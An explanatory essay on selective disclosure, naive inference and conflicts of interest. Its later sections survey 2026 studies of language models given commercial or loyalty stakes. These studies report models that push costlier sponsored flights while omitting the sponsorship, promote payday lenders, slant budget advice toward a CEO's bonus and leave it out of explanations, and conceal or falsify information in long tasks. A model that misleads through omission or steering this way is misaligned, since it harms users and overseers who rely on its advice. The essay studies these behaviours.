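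The computer draws six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant has to estimate their average. She first sees one of the numbers and says whether she thinks the average is above or below 100. The program then shows her all the remaining numbers on the side she chose. If there are fewer than three, it adds numbers from the other side to make three. A participant who said "above" therefore knows that every number she can't see is 50, 70 or 90, so she should count each one as 70. Before starting, she has to answer questions that test whether she understands the rule.

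In one task, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers missing. The four visible numbers average 130, but the estimate should be 110 if each missing number is counted as 70. The median answer among the 74 participants in this treatment was 120. A control group of 40 saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the missing ones. Their median answer was 110, so people could do the arithmetic when they saw all six numbers.

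Enke measures neglect on the same scale as the naivety weight, where 0 is a Bayesian estimate and 1 is an average of the visible numbers. Across all eight tasks, the weight was 0.4 to 0.6 higher in the group with missing numbers than in the control group, depending on the statistical method.

As in the number game, few people were near the average. Enke looked for the weight that best matched each person's answers, and for 60% of people it was either 0 or 1. Among the 53% who answered consistently enough to have an identifiable rule, 87% had a weight of 0 or 1. Those without an identifiable rule changed their approach from task to task, but they also leaned towards neglect, with an average weight of 0.35.

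Several of Enke's results suggest that the people at 1 never thought of the correction, rather than finding it too difficult. When he asked participants directly what numbers above 100, or below 100, would average, almost 80% answered correctly. In another treatment, the program showed four of eight numbers at random, so participants had no selection to correct for and only had to remember that the other four would average about 100. Many still just averaged the four numbers they saw.

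A short hint also made a large difference. When Enke told some participants to "pay attention to those randomly drawn balls that are not shown" by the program, the median weight fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. Participants already knew the rule, so the hint only reminded them that there were numbers they couldn't see. The average of 0.30 suggests that a reminder wasn't enough for some people.

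People who had already done six similar tasks, and learned the true answer after each, neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else did.

People also neglected missing numbers more when the visible numbers were harder to work with. Enke compared a version in which every number above 100 was 130 with one in which they were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. In the tasks he compared, any missing number was a 70 in both versions, so the correction was equally easy, but the weight was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the awkward numbers. Participants who were busy adding seem to have had less attention left for what was missing. An assistant that gives a user six specifications to compare could have a similar effect, whether or not its operator intends it.

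### One good attribute and one missing one

As the previous section mentioned, receivers don't become more suspicious when a sender shows one attribute and hides another. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, show how large this mistake can be. In their experiment, 120 University of Maryland students played a version of the number game without feedback. Half played with one secret number from 1 to 5. The other half played with two, and the sender could show both, one or neither. If the sender showed only one, the receiver saw it next to the words "No message".

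Senders showed only one of their two numbers in 37% of rounds, and in 78% of those rounds the number they showed was higher than the one they hid.

Senders expected receivers to guess 1.97 on average for a missing number when both were missing, but only 1.75 when the other number was visible. Receivers actually guessed 2.56 and 2.60, respectively. In the game with a single number, they guessed 2.25 when the sender withheld it, so adding a second number seems to have made them less suspicious. The missing numbers averaged about 1.8 in both games, which implies a naivety weight of about 0.38 with a single number and 0.66 for a missing number when the other was visible. Receivers thought there was a fair chance that the hidden number was higher than the one they could see.

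The senders' mistake led them to disclose more. They disclosed 33% of their 1s and 2s when they had two numbers, compared with 17% when they had one, although hiding more of them would have paid better. Participants never found out how receivers had responded, so they couldn't learn that hiding more paid better. A company that compares sales across different versions of its shopping assistant probably would learn this.

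### Choosing which test to run

An advisor can also select before the evidence exists, by deciding what to test. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) describes a researcher who wants a drug approved and can run a trial at one of two sites. At each site the drug is equally likely to work or fail. The researcher secretly learns whether it works at one of them. If it does, he runs the trial there, and if not, he runs it at the other. He gets a good result unless the drug fails at both sites, just as if he had run both trials and reported the better one.

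When the researcher uses inside knowledge to choose the site, good results rise from 50% to 75% of trials, and each is weaker evidence for the drug. A good result from a blindly chosen site would mean that the drug works at three quarters of the sites on average, but with his selection the figure is two thirds. An evaluator who overlooks the selection still believes three quarters. A bad result should lower her estimate more than it would if he had chosen blindly, because it now shows that the drug fails at both sites. Taken at face value, it would mean that the drug works at a quarter of them on average.

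In the laboratory, participants playing researchers mostly behaved as predicted, but those playing evaluators did not. In theory, inside knowledge should sometimes hurt a researcher, because evaluators who know about it become harder to convince. In the experiment, researchers always gained from it, as one would expect if evaluators corrected too little. Evaluators often gained as well. Those who were inclined to approve or roughly neutral made better decisions when the researcher could choose the site, and only those inclined to reject were worse off.

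In Degan, Li and Xie (2023), *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, some decision makers faced a human persuader and others a robot. Robots in such experiments are usually programs with a fixed strategy, so they help test whether people go wrong because they can't predict another human. Decision makers mostly responded to differences between treatments in the direction theory predicts, but they didn't allow enough for the human persuader's manipulation. Enke's results suggest that a predictable machine doesn't solve the problem, since his participants knew exactly how the program chose what to show and many still ignored what it left out.

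### When the pool and the stake are unknown

Participants in these experiments had information that a chatbot user usually lacks. Receivers in the urn game knew the sender's stake and the size of its pool, and Enke's participants knew the program's rule, so their errors are like Ben's. The experiments don't measure how much larger these errors would be if people were also wrong about the stake or the pool.

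The urn game suggests roughly how large the error could be for the user described earlier, who reasons correctly but thinks the assistant had three reviews when it had 50. After seeing three A-grade reviews, she will be 99% sure that the machine is good, when she should be 53% sure. Her error of 46 points is nearly four times the 12-point average that Farina and colleagues found among receivers who knew that the pool held 50. A user who doesn't know about the commission, and assumes the assistant picked three reviews at random, would also be 99% sure. Conversely, if the assistant had only three reviews and a suspicious user assumes it had 50, she will be 53% sure that the machine is good when she should be 99% sure.

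## Do AI advisors with a stake leave things out?

The assistant that hides poor repair records to earn a commission has been hypothetical so far, and the senders in the experiments were people or simple programs. In 2026, several research groups gave language models a stake and recorded what the models recommended, said and omitted.

### Where a stake can come from

A language model earns nothing, so any stake it has comes from someone else. An operator can give the model a stake through the system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives before a conversation and that users normally don't see. A sponsor can pay the operator to do this.

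Training can also give a model a stake that nobody wrote down. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information. It may be agreeing with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement over accuracy. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that it can meet more easily if the user believes in the supplement. A model may also favour the person it reports to without being asked.

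### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

OpenAI (2026) began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for logged-in US adults on its Free and Go plans. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

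OpenAI promises on its help pages that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses, and that ads are clearly labeled. If this is true, an ad next to an answer is no reason to suspect that the answer leaves something out. But users cannot check this. Ad revenue also gives the company a reason to want people to use the free version more, and users can't see whether that affects how it trains the model.

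Ads and answers in ChatGPT may become harder to tell apart. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes OpenAI as exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers. Users should presumably treat such an agent as they would any other salesman.

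*Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* (Rumage, 2026) reported in February that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot, though Google showed them in its AI search tools.

### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when the operator's instructions favour sponsors. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation (be truthful, informative, relevant and clear) and from US advertising regulation, and derived seven ways in which an assistant could put the company ahead of the user:

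- **Open promotion.** The assistant recommends a more expensive sponsored product over an equivalent one, interrupts a purchase to suggest a sponsor, refers the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself, or recommends a sponsor's harmful service.
- **Embellishment.** It uses lies or flowery language to make the sponsored product look better.
- **Omission.** It hides a flaw in the sponsored product, or hides the fact that somebody is paying for the recommendation.

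Most of the tests took place on an imaginary flight-booking site. The system prompt instructed the model to favour three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random. One version read "guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model could choose between a sponsored flight and a cheaper one from another airline. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but the prices in their appendix, 1,200 to 1,500 for sponsored flights and 500 to 699 for the others, make it more than twice as expensive on average.

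Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored flight in at least some cases, GPT-5.1 in 88% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. The researchers found omissions but no false statements about either flight. The last two columns of the table show how often a model that brought up the sponsored flight left out its price or the sponsorship, averaged across conditions.

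| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the price | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

In these results, the models that promoted sponsors more were not consistently the ones that left more out. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsors the most and was also the most likely to disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them the least, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed that the flight was sponsored. On average, the models in this test left out the price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time.

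Users can correct for a missing price more easily than for a missing sponsorship notice. Everyone knows that a flight has a price and that a booking site has it, so a careful user should assume the worst if the price is missing, even if she only slightly suspects that the advisor has a stake. Nothing shows the user that a sponsorship notice is missing, and its absence hides the stake itself, which puts her in Anna's position.

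How much a user should infer when an assistant doesn't mention a sponsor depends on the model. Suppose she thinks one in three suggestions is sponsored, and that an assistant never claims a sponsor it doesn't have. If Grok 4.1 Fast suggests a flight without mentioning a sponsor, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the flight is sponsored to about 16%. If Claude 4.5 Opus does the same, she should leave it at 33%, because that model hardly ever mentions a sponsor even when it has one.

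### Were the models just following instructions?

The system prompts asked the models to favour the sponsors, so a sceptic could argue that the study only measures whether models follow instructions. Wu and colleagues reply that their wording encouraged promotion without requiring it, and that models given the same prompts behaved very differently from one another.

They support this with a test in which a user short of money asked for advice. The system prompt included an instruction to promote two payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, when "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of cases, and every other model did so in at least 60%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini also often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time when the prompt added that they should act only in the customer's best interests, which obedience can't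 easily explain.

Even so, the objection somewhat weakens the promotion results. A model that steers customers towards sponsors when instructed to has shown no bias of its own. The models also behaved differently from a sender with a financial stake. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20% of the ticket price, most models showed no consistent response and responded more to the user's wealth.

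The objection is weaker against the omissions, because none of the flight prompts asked the model to hide a price or a sponsor. But the omissions may have an innocent explanation, since some prompts told the model to answer in a set format and add nothing else. GPT-4o left out the price in 58% to 68% of those answers, compared with 9% to 12% when it reasoned first. Every flight prompt also named sponsors, so the study can't show how often the same models would leave out a price without them.

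A user of such a booking site doesn't need to know whether the assistant is biased or following instructions, because the operator wrote the instructions, so operator and assistant act as one sender. The distinction matters when an operator has given no such instructions. We can also infer little about ChatGPT's ads from the results if, as OpenAI says, those ads run on a separate system.

### When the advisor could be vague

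*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) used Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, described earlier. It gave AI models an explicit payoff instead of an instruction to promote something, and let them decide how much to reveal.

Suppose a washing machine has a reliability score between 0 and 1, and the assistant has a bias of 0.12, meaning it does best when the user's guess is 0.12 too high. If the user believed exact scores, the assistant would add 0.12 to each one, so exact scores can't remain credible. The assistant can still be credible if it says only "poor" for a score below 0.26 and "good" for anything higher. The user then guesses the middle of the range, 0.13 after "poor" and 0.63 after "good". For a machine that scores exactly 0.26, the best guess for the assistant would be 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so the two words work equally well for it.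 "Poor" works better for a lower score and "good" for a higher one, so the assistant has no reason to lie.

A third word wouldn't work, because each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.48, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0.04, four ranges fit, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. The theory therefore predicts that an advisor with a larger stake will be vaguer.

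Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models, which produced 39,569 messages. Each model was given the true score, its bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message. Without a hint about the theory, the models stated the true score when they had no bias and typically added the bias to the score when they had one. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 would report a score of 0.50 as 0.62. On a measure of how much the messages revealed, where 1 means everything, the models averaged 0.82 at this bias, while the theory allows at most 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

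A user who knows about the bias and this habit can subtract 0.12 to recover the true score. A user who doesn't know about the bias will guess 0.12 too high, so her average squared error will be about 0.014. That is still lower than the 0.035 she would get from an assistant that followed the theory and said only "poor" or "good", even if she interpreted it perfectly.

Some models could produce the vague answer. When the prompt included the number of ranges the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Four models without extended reasoning almost never gave one. The formula is probably in the training data, so the successful models may have reproduced it from there rather than derived it.

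The models also had no reason to be vague in this test. The receiver was a statistical program that learned what each model's messages meant and so corrected for the exaggeration. A sender facing such a receiver loses more by being vague than by revealing everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

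### Advice that suits the boss

A stake can also affect advice when there is no instruction to favour anyone. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on research, marketing or equipment. The CEO would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to reach the target in half the trials and to fall $30,000 short in the rest. Cutting research or marketing would close the gap, but cutting equipment would not, because equipment spending doesn't reduce operating income in the same way.

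The system prompt said that the model reported to the CEO, the board or an outside auditor. It also told the model to be objective and to consider long-term value. So and Imas measured the share of the budget that each model recommended cutting.

When the company was about to miss the target, models reporting to the CEO recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the research and marketing budgets than when it wasn't. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. Equipment recommendations barely changed. All three groups recommended larger cuts, which may be a partly reasonable response to the shortfall. The evidence of loyalty to the CEO is the 3.8-point gap between the CEO and auditor groups. If the reporting line made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time.

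A follow-up with four models gives stronger evidence. Each model always reported to the CEO, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The shortfall increased the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the CEO stood to gain and by 4.2 points when the other executive did.

In another follow-up, So and Imas told the models how much future value the company would lose by cutting research. The gap between the CEO and auditor conditions was 7.8 points without DeepSeek R1, which they excluded because its results went sharply the other way, and 4.2 points with it. Most of the 7.8 points came from models reporting to the auditor, which recommended smaller cuts when the bonus was at stake. Models reporting to the CEO hardly changed their recommendations. In the main experiment, three of the eight models showed no significant response to the CEO's bonus.

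Many of the models disclosed the bonus. When it was at stake, 41% of the explanations written for the auditor mentioned it. The stake also made models 14.5 points more likely to calculate how a cut would affect the bonus when they reported to the CEO, compared with 4.2 points when they reported to the auditor. They often presented the bonus as a business reason, without calling it a conflict of interest. This openness helps a reader who can recognise the conflict herself more than one like Ben, who sees the stake but doesn't ask how it shaped the advice.

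Other explanations left the bonus out. In one case, the model reasoned that ending a research programme would secure the CEO's bonus, but that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. The explanation it sent to the CEO recommended ending the programme because the lead chemist had left and margins were under pressure. The CEO presumably knew about his bonus, but a director who later relied on this explanation would not be able to tell that the model had considered it.

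Four models responded less to the shortfall when given an extra instruction that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation. Their response fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general instruction to identify conflicts had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

### When is an omission strategic?

So and Imas do not call it concealment when the model leaves the bonus out of that explanation. The explanation was shorter than the reasoning and had a different purpose, so the model may have dropped the bonus for brevity. It is hard to tell concealment from brevity in any study of omissions, because every answer leaves out most of what it could include.

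Shi and colleagues distinguish three ways of misleading people. Fabrication is producing false content, and omission is leaving out relevant true information. Pragmatic distortion is saying true but misleading things, for example by choosing only favourable evidence, and it includes what this reference calls selection. They call a misleading answer strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would serve that objective, and chooses the answer for that reason, so a misleading answer that is merely a side effect of training doesn't qualify.

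They describe four kinds of evidence that researchers can use:

- They can change the incentive and see whether the behaviour changes.
- They can read the model's reasoning for signs of a plan to mislead.
- They can check whether the model does what it said it would do.
- They can examine the model's internal activity for signs that it represents something as true while saying something else.

To study recommendations, So and Imas used the first of these. Their reasoning excerpts offer some evidence of the second kind, but a model can leave things out of its written reasoning too.

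The washing machine case shows how the first method could distinguish strategic omissions from those made to save space. The assistant in the first section mentioned the repair record for most good machines but few poor ones. If it had left records out only to save space, it should have omitted good and poor ones about equally often. A habit of sounding positive could also explain the difference, so a tester should repeat the test without the commission but with the same length limit. If the difference disappears, the commission caused it.

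A tester could also reverse the stake by asking whether to replace a machine the user already owns. An assistant that omits facts to make a sale should then leave out that machine's good records. Such evidence would show that the stake drives the omissions. Researchers would need evidence from the model's reasoning or internal activity to show that it also represents the user's false belief as useful.

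Some omissions become visible only over a long conversation. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated supervisor, with unexpected events adding pressure. Another model then read the whole record and marked each deceptive step as falsification, concealment or equivocation (evading a direct answer). Falsification was the most common. Reading the whole record revealed 7.1% more deceptive steps than reading only the step after each event, and up to 12.6% of the additional cases involved subtle omissions or delayed misrepresentations. The study didn't compare the same omission with and without a reason for it, so these labels depend on the second model's judgment of what the first should have said.

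Tests for omission are uncommon. Shi and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission and only three address pragmatic distortion. They explain that omission is hard to test because someone first has to specify what the model should have said.

For a user deciding about one washing machine, the motive behind an omission matters less than its pattern. If the assistant from the first section leaves out a record, there is an 82% chance that the record is poor, whether the cause is a commission or a habit of cheerfulness learned in training. The motive matters when she asks about something else. She should expect omissions caused by a commission to change direction when the commission does, whereas an assistant trained to be cheerful would go on leaving out bad news.

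## Does telling people about the stake produce the correction?

The obvious remedy for Anna is to tell her about the commission. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest relies on such disclosure. The hypothesis is that people who know about an advisor's stake can discount the advice accordingly.

To correct for the stake, Anna has to notice the disclosure, work out which way the advice leans, and estimate by how much. People can fail at even the first step. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people an early warning system for manipulative chatbots. The participants rarely used a side panel that listed the chatbot's tactics, and paid more attention to small tags beneath the messages.

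Knowing which way the advice leans may not help much either. In a test reported in Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States after seeing suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, and others that the person wanted a low one. Others read that it was random, or that its source "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another". Answers followed the suggestions, and the wording of the notice made no detectable difference.

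The number game suggests how much a perfect notice could achieve, because every receiver in it knew exactly what the sender stood to gain. Without feedback, their naivety weight was still about 0.3 to 0.4. Suppose an assistant has the repair record 75% of the time, and Anna learns about the commission and then reasons like a receiver with a weight of 0.4. She would still have a milder version of Ben's problem. After silence she would guess about 0.40, compared with 0.50 before the notice and 0.33 with full correction.

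### Jars of coins

An experiment on the effect of disclosing an advisor's stake has to compare people who are told about it with people who are not, and let advisors react to the disclosure too. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) did this with jars of coins.

In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University were assigned to be advisors or estimators of the value of jars of coins. Advisors examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an advisor's suggested value and wrote down their own. An estimator could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and earned nothing for a guess off by more than $5.

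In one condition, advisors also earned more when the estimate was accurate, and estimators knew this. In the other two, advisors earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. In one of these, estimators were told in bold, underlined type beneath the suggestion that the advisor's pay depended on how high the estimate was. In the other, the form included nothing about the advisor's pay.

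| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Paid for accuracy, disclosed | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
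| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisors with a stake exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the stake. Their suggestions were $3.32 above their own private estimates without disclosure and $7.10 above them with it. Estimators who saw the notice marked the advice down further, but not by enough. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who didn't know about the stake, while advisors earned more. The increase in error is statistically clear, but the changes in earnings are borderline, and each could be due to chance.

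The condition with aligned interests provides a rough baseline for measuring the correction. Without disclosure, advice was $3.68 higher than in that condition and guesses were $2.60 higher, so estimators had removed about 29% of the inflation. With disclosure, advice was $7.68 higher and guesses were $3.93 higher, so they had removed about 49%. Disclosure led to a larger correction, but the inflation left in the guesses still grew by about half because the inflation in the advice more than doubled.

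For the estimators who saw the notice, this implies a naivety weight of about 0.5. The weight only partly measures Ben's mistake, because these estimators knew which way the advice leaned but not how far. They would have had trouble finding out, since the exaggeration varied widely between advisors, with a standard deviation of $6.35, nearly as large as its average. Taking $7.10 off every suggestion would have corrected some advisors' suggestions too much and others' too little.

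### A better-informed test

The coin jars are a flawed test because people tend to underestimate how much money a jar holds. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and discounting it could make a guess worse. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further from the true amount than without disclosure.

Cain and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators received a photograph, a map and details such as the number of rooms. Advisors also saw the tax assessment and recent prices of similar houses. Each pair stayed together for four rounds. Advisors had to copy out the disclosure by hand so that estimators wouldn't miss it.

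Advisors' private estimates were now fairly accurate, but the results were similar. Advisors suggested prices $31,351 above their own estimates when their stake was undisclosed and $51,562 above when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure. By the same arithmetic as before, they removed about 49% of the inflation, compared with 41% without disclosure. Their guesses averaged $229,605 with disclosure and $221,209 without, a difference that could be due to chance. With disclosure, estimators' earnings fell significantly, from $1.37 to 87 cents a house. Advisors' earnings rose from $2.67 to $2.98, which could also be due to chance.

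In both experiments, estimators learned the true values in the later rounds, but this feedback didn't measurably help them. They had only two or three rounds in which to use it, whereas receivers in the number game had 45.

### Why disclosure made the advice worse

Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an advisor who expects the estimator to discount the advice can inflate it further to compensate. If estimators remove half of any inflation, an advisor who wants a guess $4 too high has to add $8.

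The other mechanism is moral licensing. Most advisors feel some obligation to be fair, which limits how much they exaggerate. Once the estimator has been warned, exaggerating can seem acceptable, and the advisor feels less guilty about it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both mechanisms as ways disclosure can make advice more biased.

The distinction between strategic exaggeration and moral licensing matters for AI. A company could exaggerate strategically by rewriting its assistant's instructions after a disclosure rule takes effect, and it could measure how much extra promotion it needed to restore sales. Moral licensing would require the assistant, or the people who write its instructions, to feel less bound by fairness. So and Imas's conflict-of-interest warning had the opposite effect on their models, but it also told the models to ignore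 the bonus, which an ordinary disclosure rule wouldn't do.

Disclosure can do harm without either mechanism. In Li and Madarász's model, where nobody can check the advisor's claims, revealing the advisor's bias can make the advice itself less precise, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

### Knowing better and complying anyway

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), found that a person can draw the right conclusion from a disclosure and still follow the advice. Their experiments used two lotteries, A and B, each decided by a die roll. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred lottery A. An advisor recommended one lottery to a chooser, who saw the full list of prizes before picking. Advisors with a conflict of interest got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. In the disclosure condition, these advisors had to write a note explaining this, including the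 words "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

Most of these advisors recommended B, with or without the note. Among choosers, 42% picked B when the advisors did not disclose their stake and 76% picked it when they did. With larger prizes and a wider gap between the lotteries, the figures were 30% and 75%.

Choosers who received the note and a recommendation of B trusted the advice less, but they also felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it and wanted more to help the advisor. The note, which the law intends as a warning, therefore works as a request for a favour. Sah and colleagues call this a panhandler effect, after people who give to a beggar they would have crossed the street to avoid.

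These choosers know about the stake and can see that A is better, but they follow the advice anyway, so they are making neither Anna's mistake nor Ben's. Their naivety weight could be zero, since it describes their beliefs rather than their choices.

The same experiment offers some evidence of moral licensing. Advisors whose choosers picked B could privately choose a lottery for themselves. Among those who had recommended B, 33% took A if they had not disclosed their stake, compared with 62% if they had. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisors who had not disclosed their stake took B to persuade themselves that they had not misled anyone.

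The pressure probably matters less with a chatbot. Sah and colleagues found that it was weaker when the chooser decided in private, could change her mind later, or learned about the stake from someone other than the advisor. When the experimenters disclosed the stake in a note, 53% of choosers picked B, compared with 75% when the advisor did so in person. A chatbot user normally decides alone, with no human advisor watching. Still, the result suggests that a notice in the app's own display may be safer than one in the assistant's friendly voice.

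A related problem with face-to-face advice may also be weaker with software. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that after a disclosure, people worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation. A third problem can arise without social contact. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, a study of blogs, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that readers can take a disclosure as a sign of the blogger's expertise, and so find the post more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A hurried user might likewise conclude that an assistant with a commercial partner knows the partner's products unusually well.

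### When disclosure helped

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses experiments by Koch and Schmidt, Church and Kuang, and Sah in which disclosure made advisors more honest. Feedback, sanctions and professional norms can restrain an advisor who might otherwise exaggerate. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. A doctor who sincerely believes in the drug she is paid to promote shows her patients no sign of deliberate lying.

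Reputation may also restrain advisors, but not reliably. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisors who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

This dispute is mostly about advisors who choose how far to exaggerate in each conversation. A chatbot operator sets its policy once for all users, so a regulator could punish it for a pattern that can't be seen in a single chat. Concern for its reputation may restrain the operator less, because faults in a washing machine it recommends take years to appear and most users would blame the manufacturer.

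### Investors who took analysts literally

The stock market offers a test with real money and experienced advisors. Banks employ analysts who publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. An analyst is called affiliated if the bank also earns fees from that company, for example by underwriting its share issues. The tie is public, since the prospectus for a share issue names its underwriters.

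Analysts' recommendations lean strongly towards buying. According to figures that Cain cites, analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s and about fifty by the end of the decade. When "sell" is this rare, "hold" is close to the worst rating an analyst will give, and an investor should treat it as bad news.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange trading records to see which investors corrected for analysts' incentives. Large traders, who are mostly institutions, sold after a "hold" and showed no unusual reaction to a "buy". Small traders, who are mostly individuals, took both recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold". Large traders also discounted positive recommendations more when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders made no such distinction,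 and the shares they bought on the recommendations did worse than comparable investments.

Large traders made the correction, so it is possible outside a laboratory. Small traders didn't, so publicly available information isn't enough by itself, but we can't tell from the trading records whether they were making Anna's mistake or Ben's. A prominent notice beside each recommendation would help only with Anna's. Institutions also had advantages that a notice can't supply, such as experience of many past recommendations and staff whose job is to interpret them.

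### Telling users what the chatbot's instructions are

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice weakens a chatbot's influence. They asked 1,500 British adults how much they supported a policy, had them chat with a bot that argued for it, and asked again. They presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and instructed the bot to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing its goal.

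One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent card and a banner stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same card with the bot's instructions quoted on it, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its aim.

| Notice | Average rise in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 |

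The label had no measurable effect, although 97.8% of the participants who saw it remembered it. It added no new information, since 98% to 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI even without it.

Showing participants the bot's instructions halved its influence. Those who read them mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The campaign framing had already given everyone some reason to expect one-sided arguments, so the instructions may have worked partly as a reminder, like the hint that reduced neglect in Enke's experiment. The order to conceal may alarm people most, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they can't separate its effect from those of the aim and the method.

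Halving the bot's influence doesn't necessarily mean that people made half the correction they should have. The bot argued with facts, some of them presumably true and relevant, so a rational participant might have moved by 2 points or by 10. Judging whether people discounted correctly requires knowing what they should have believed after seeing all the evidence, which Farina and colleagues could work out because they used balls from an urn.

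Smith and colleagues' experiment comes closer to having a known right answer, because its chatbot pushed people towards harmful conclusions, such as taking high risks with their money. Of the 488 people who asked it for advice, 238 used an interface that began flagging the bot's manipulative tactics after its third reply. They could click on a flagged message to see the suspect phrase highlighted, along with the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the bot's aim than the beliefs of people who saw no flags. If the right response was not to move at all, about a fifth of the bot's influence went uncorrected.

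This effect is larger than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, but the interface also did more, pointing to specific phrases and repeating its warnings as the conversation went on. The bot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so people who pushed back after a warning may have received milder advice.

The interface also depended on information that no ordinary user has. Smith and colleagues took the tactics and aims from the bot's plan for each reply. When they asked another language model to identify tactics from the conversation alone, its labels rarely matched human readers' labels more often than chance would predict. The human readers agreed only moderately with each other.

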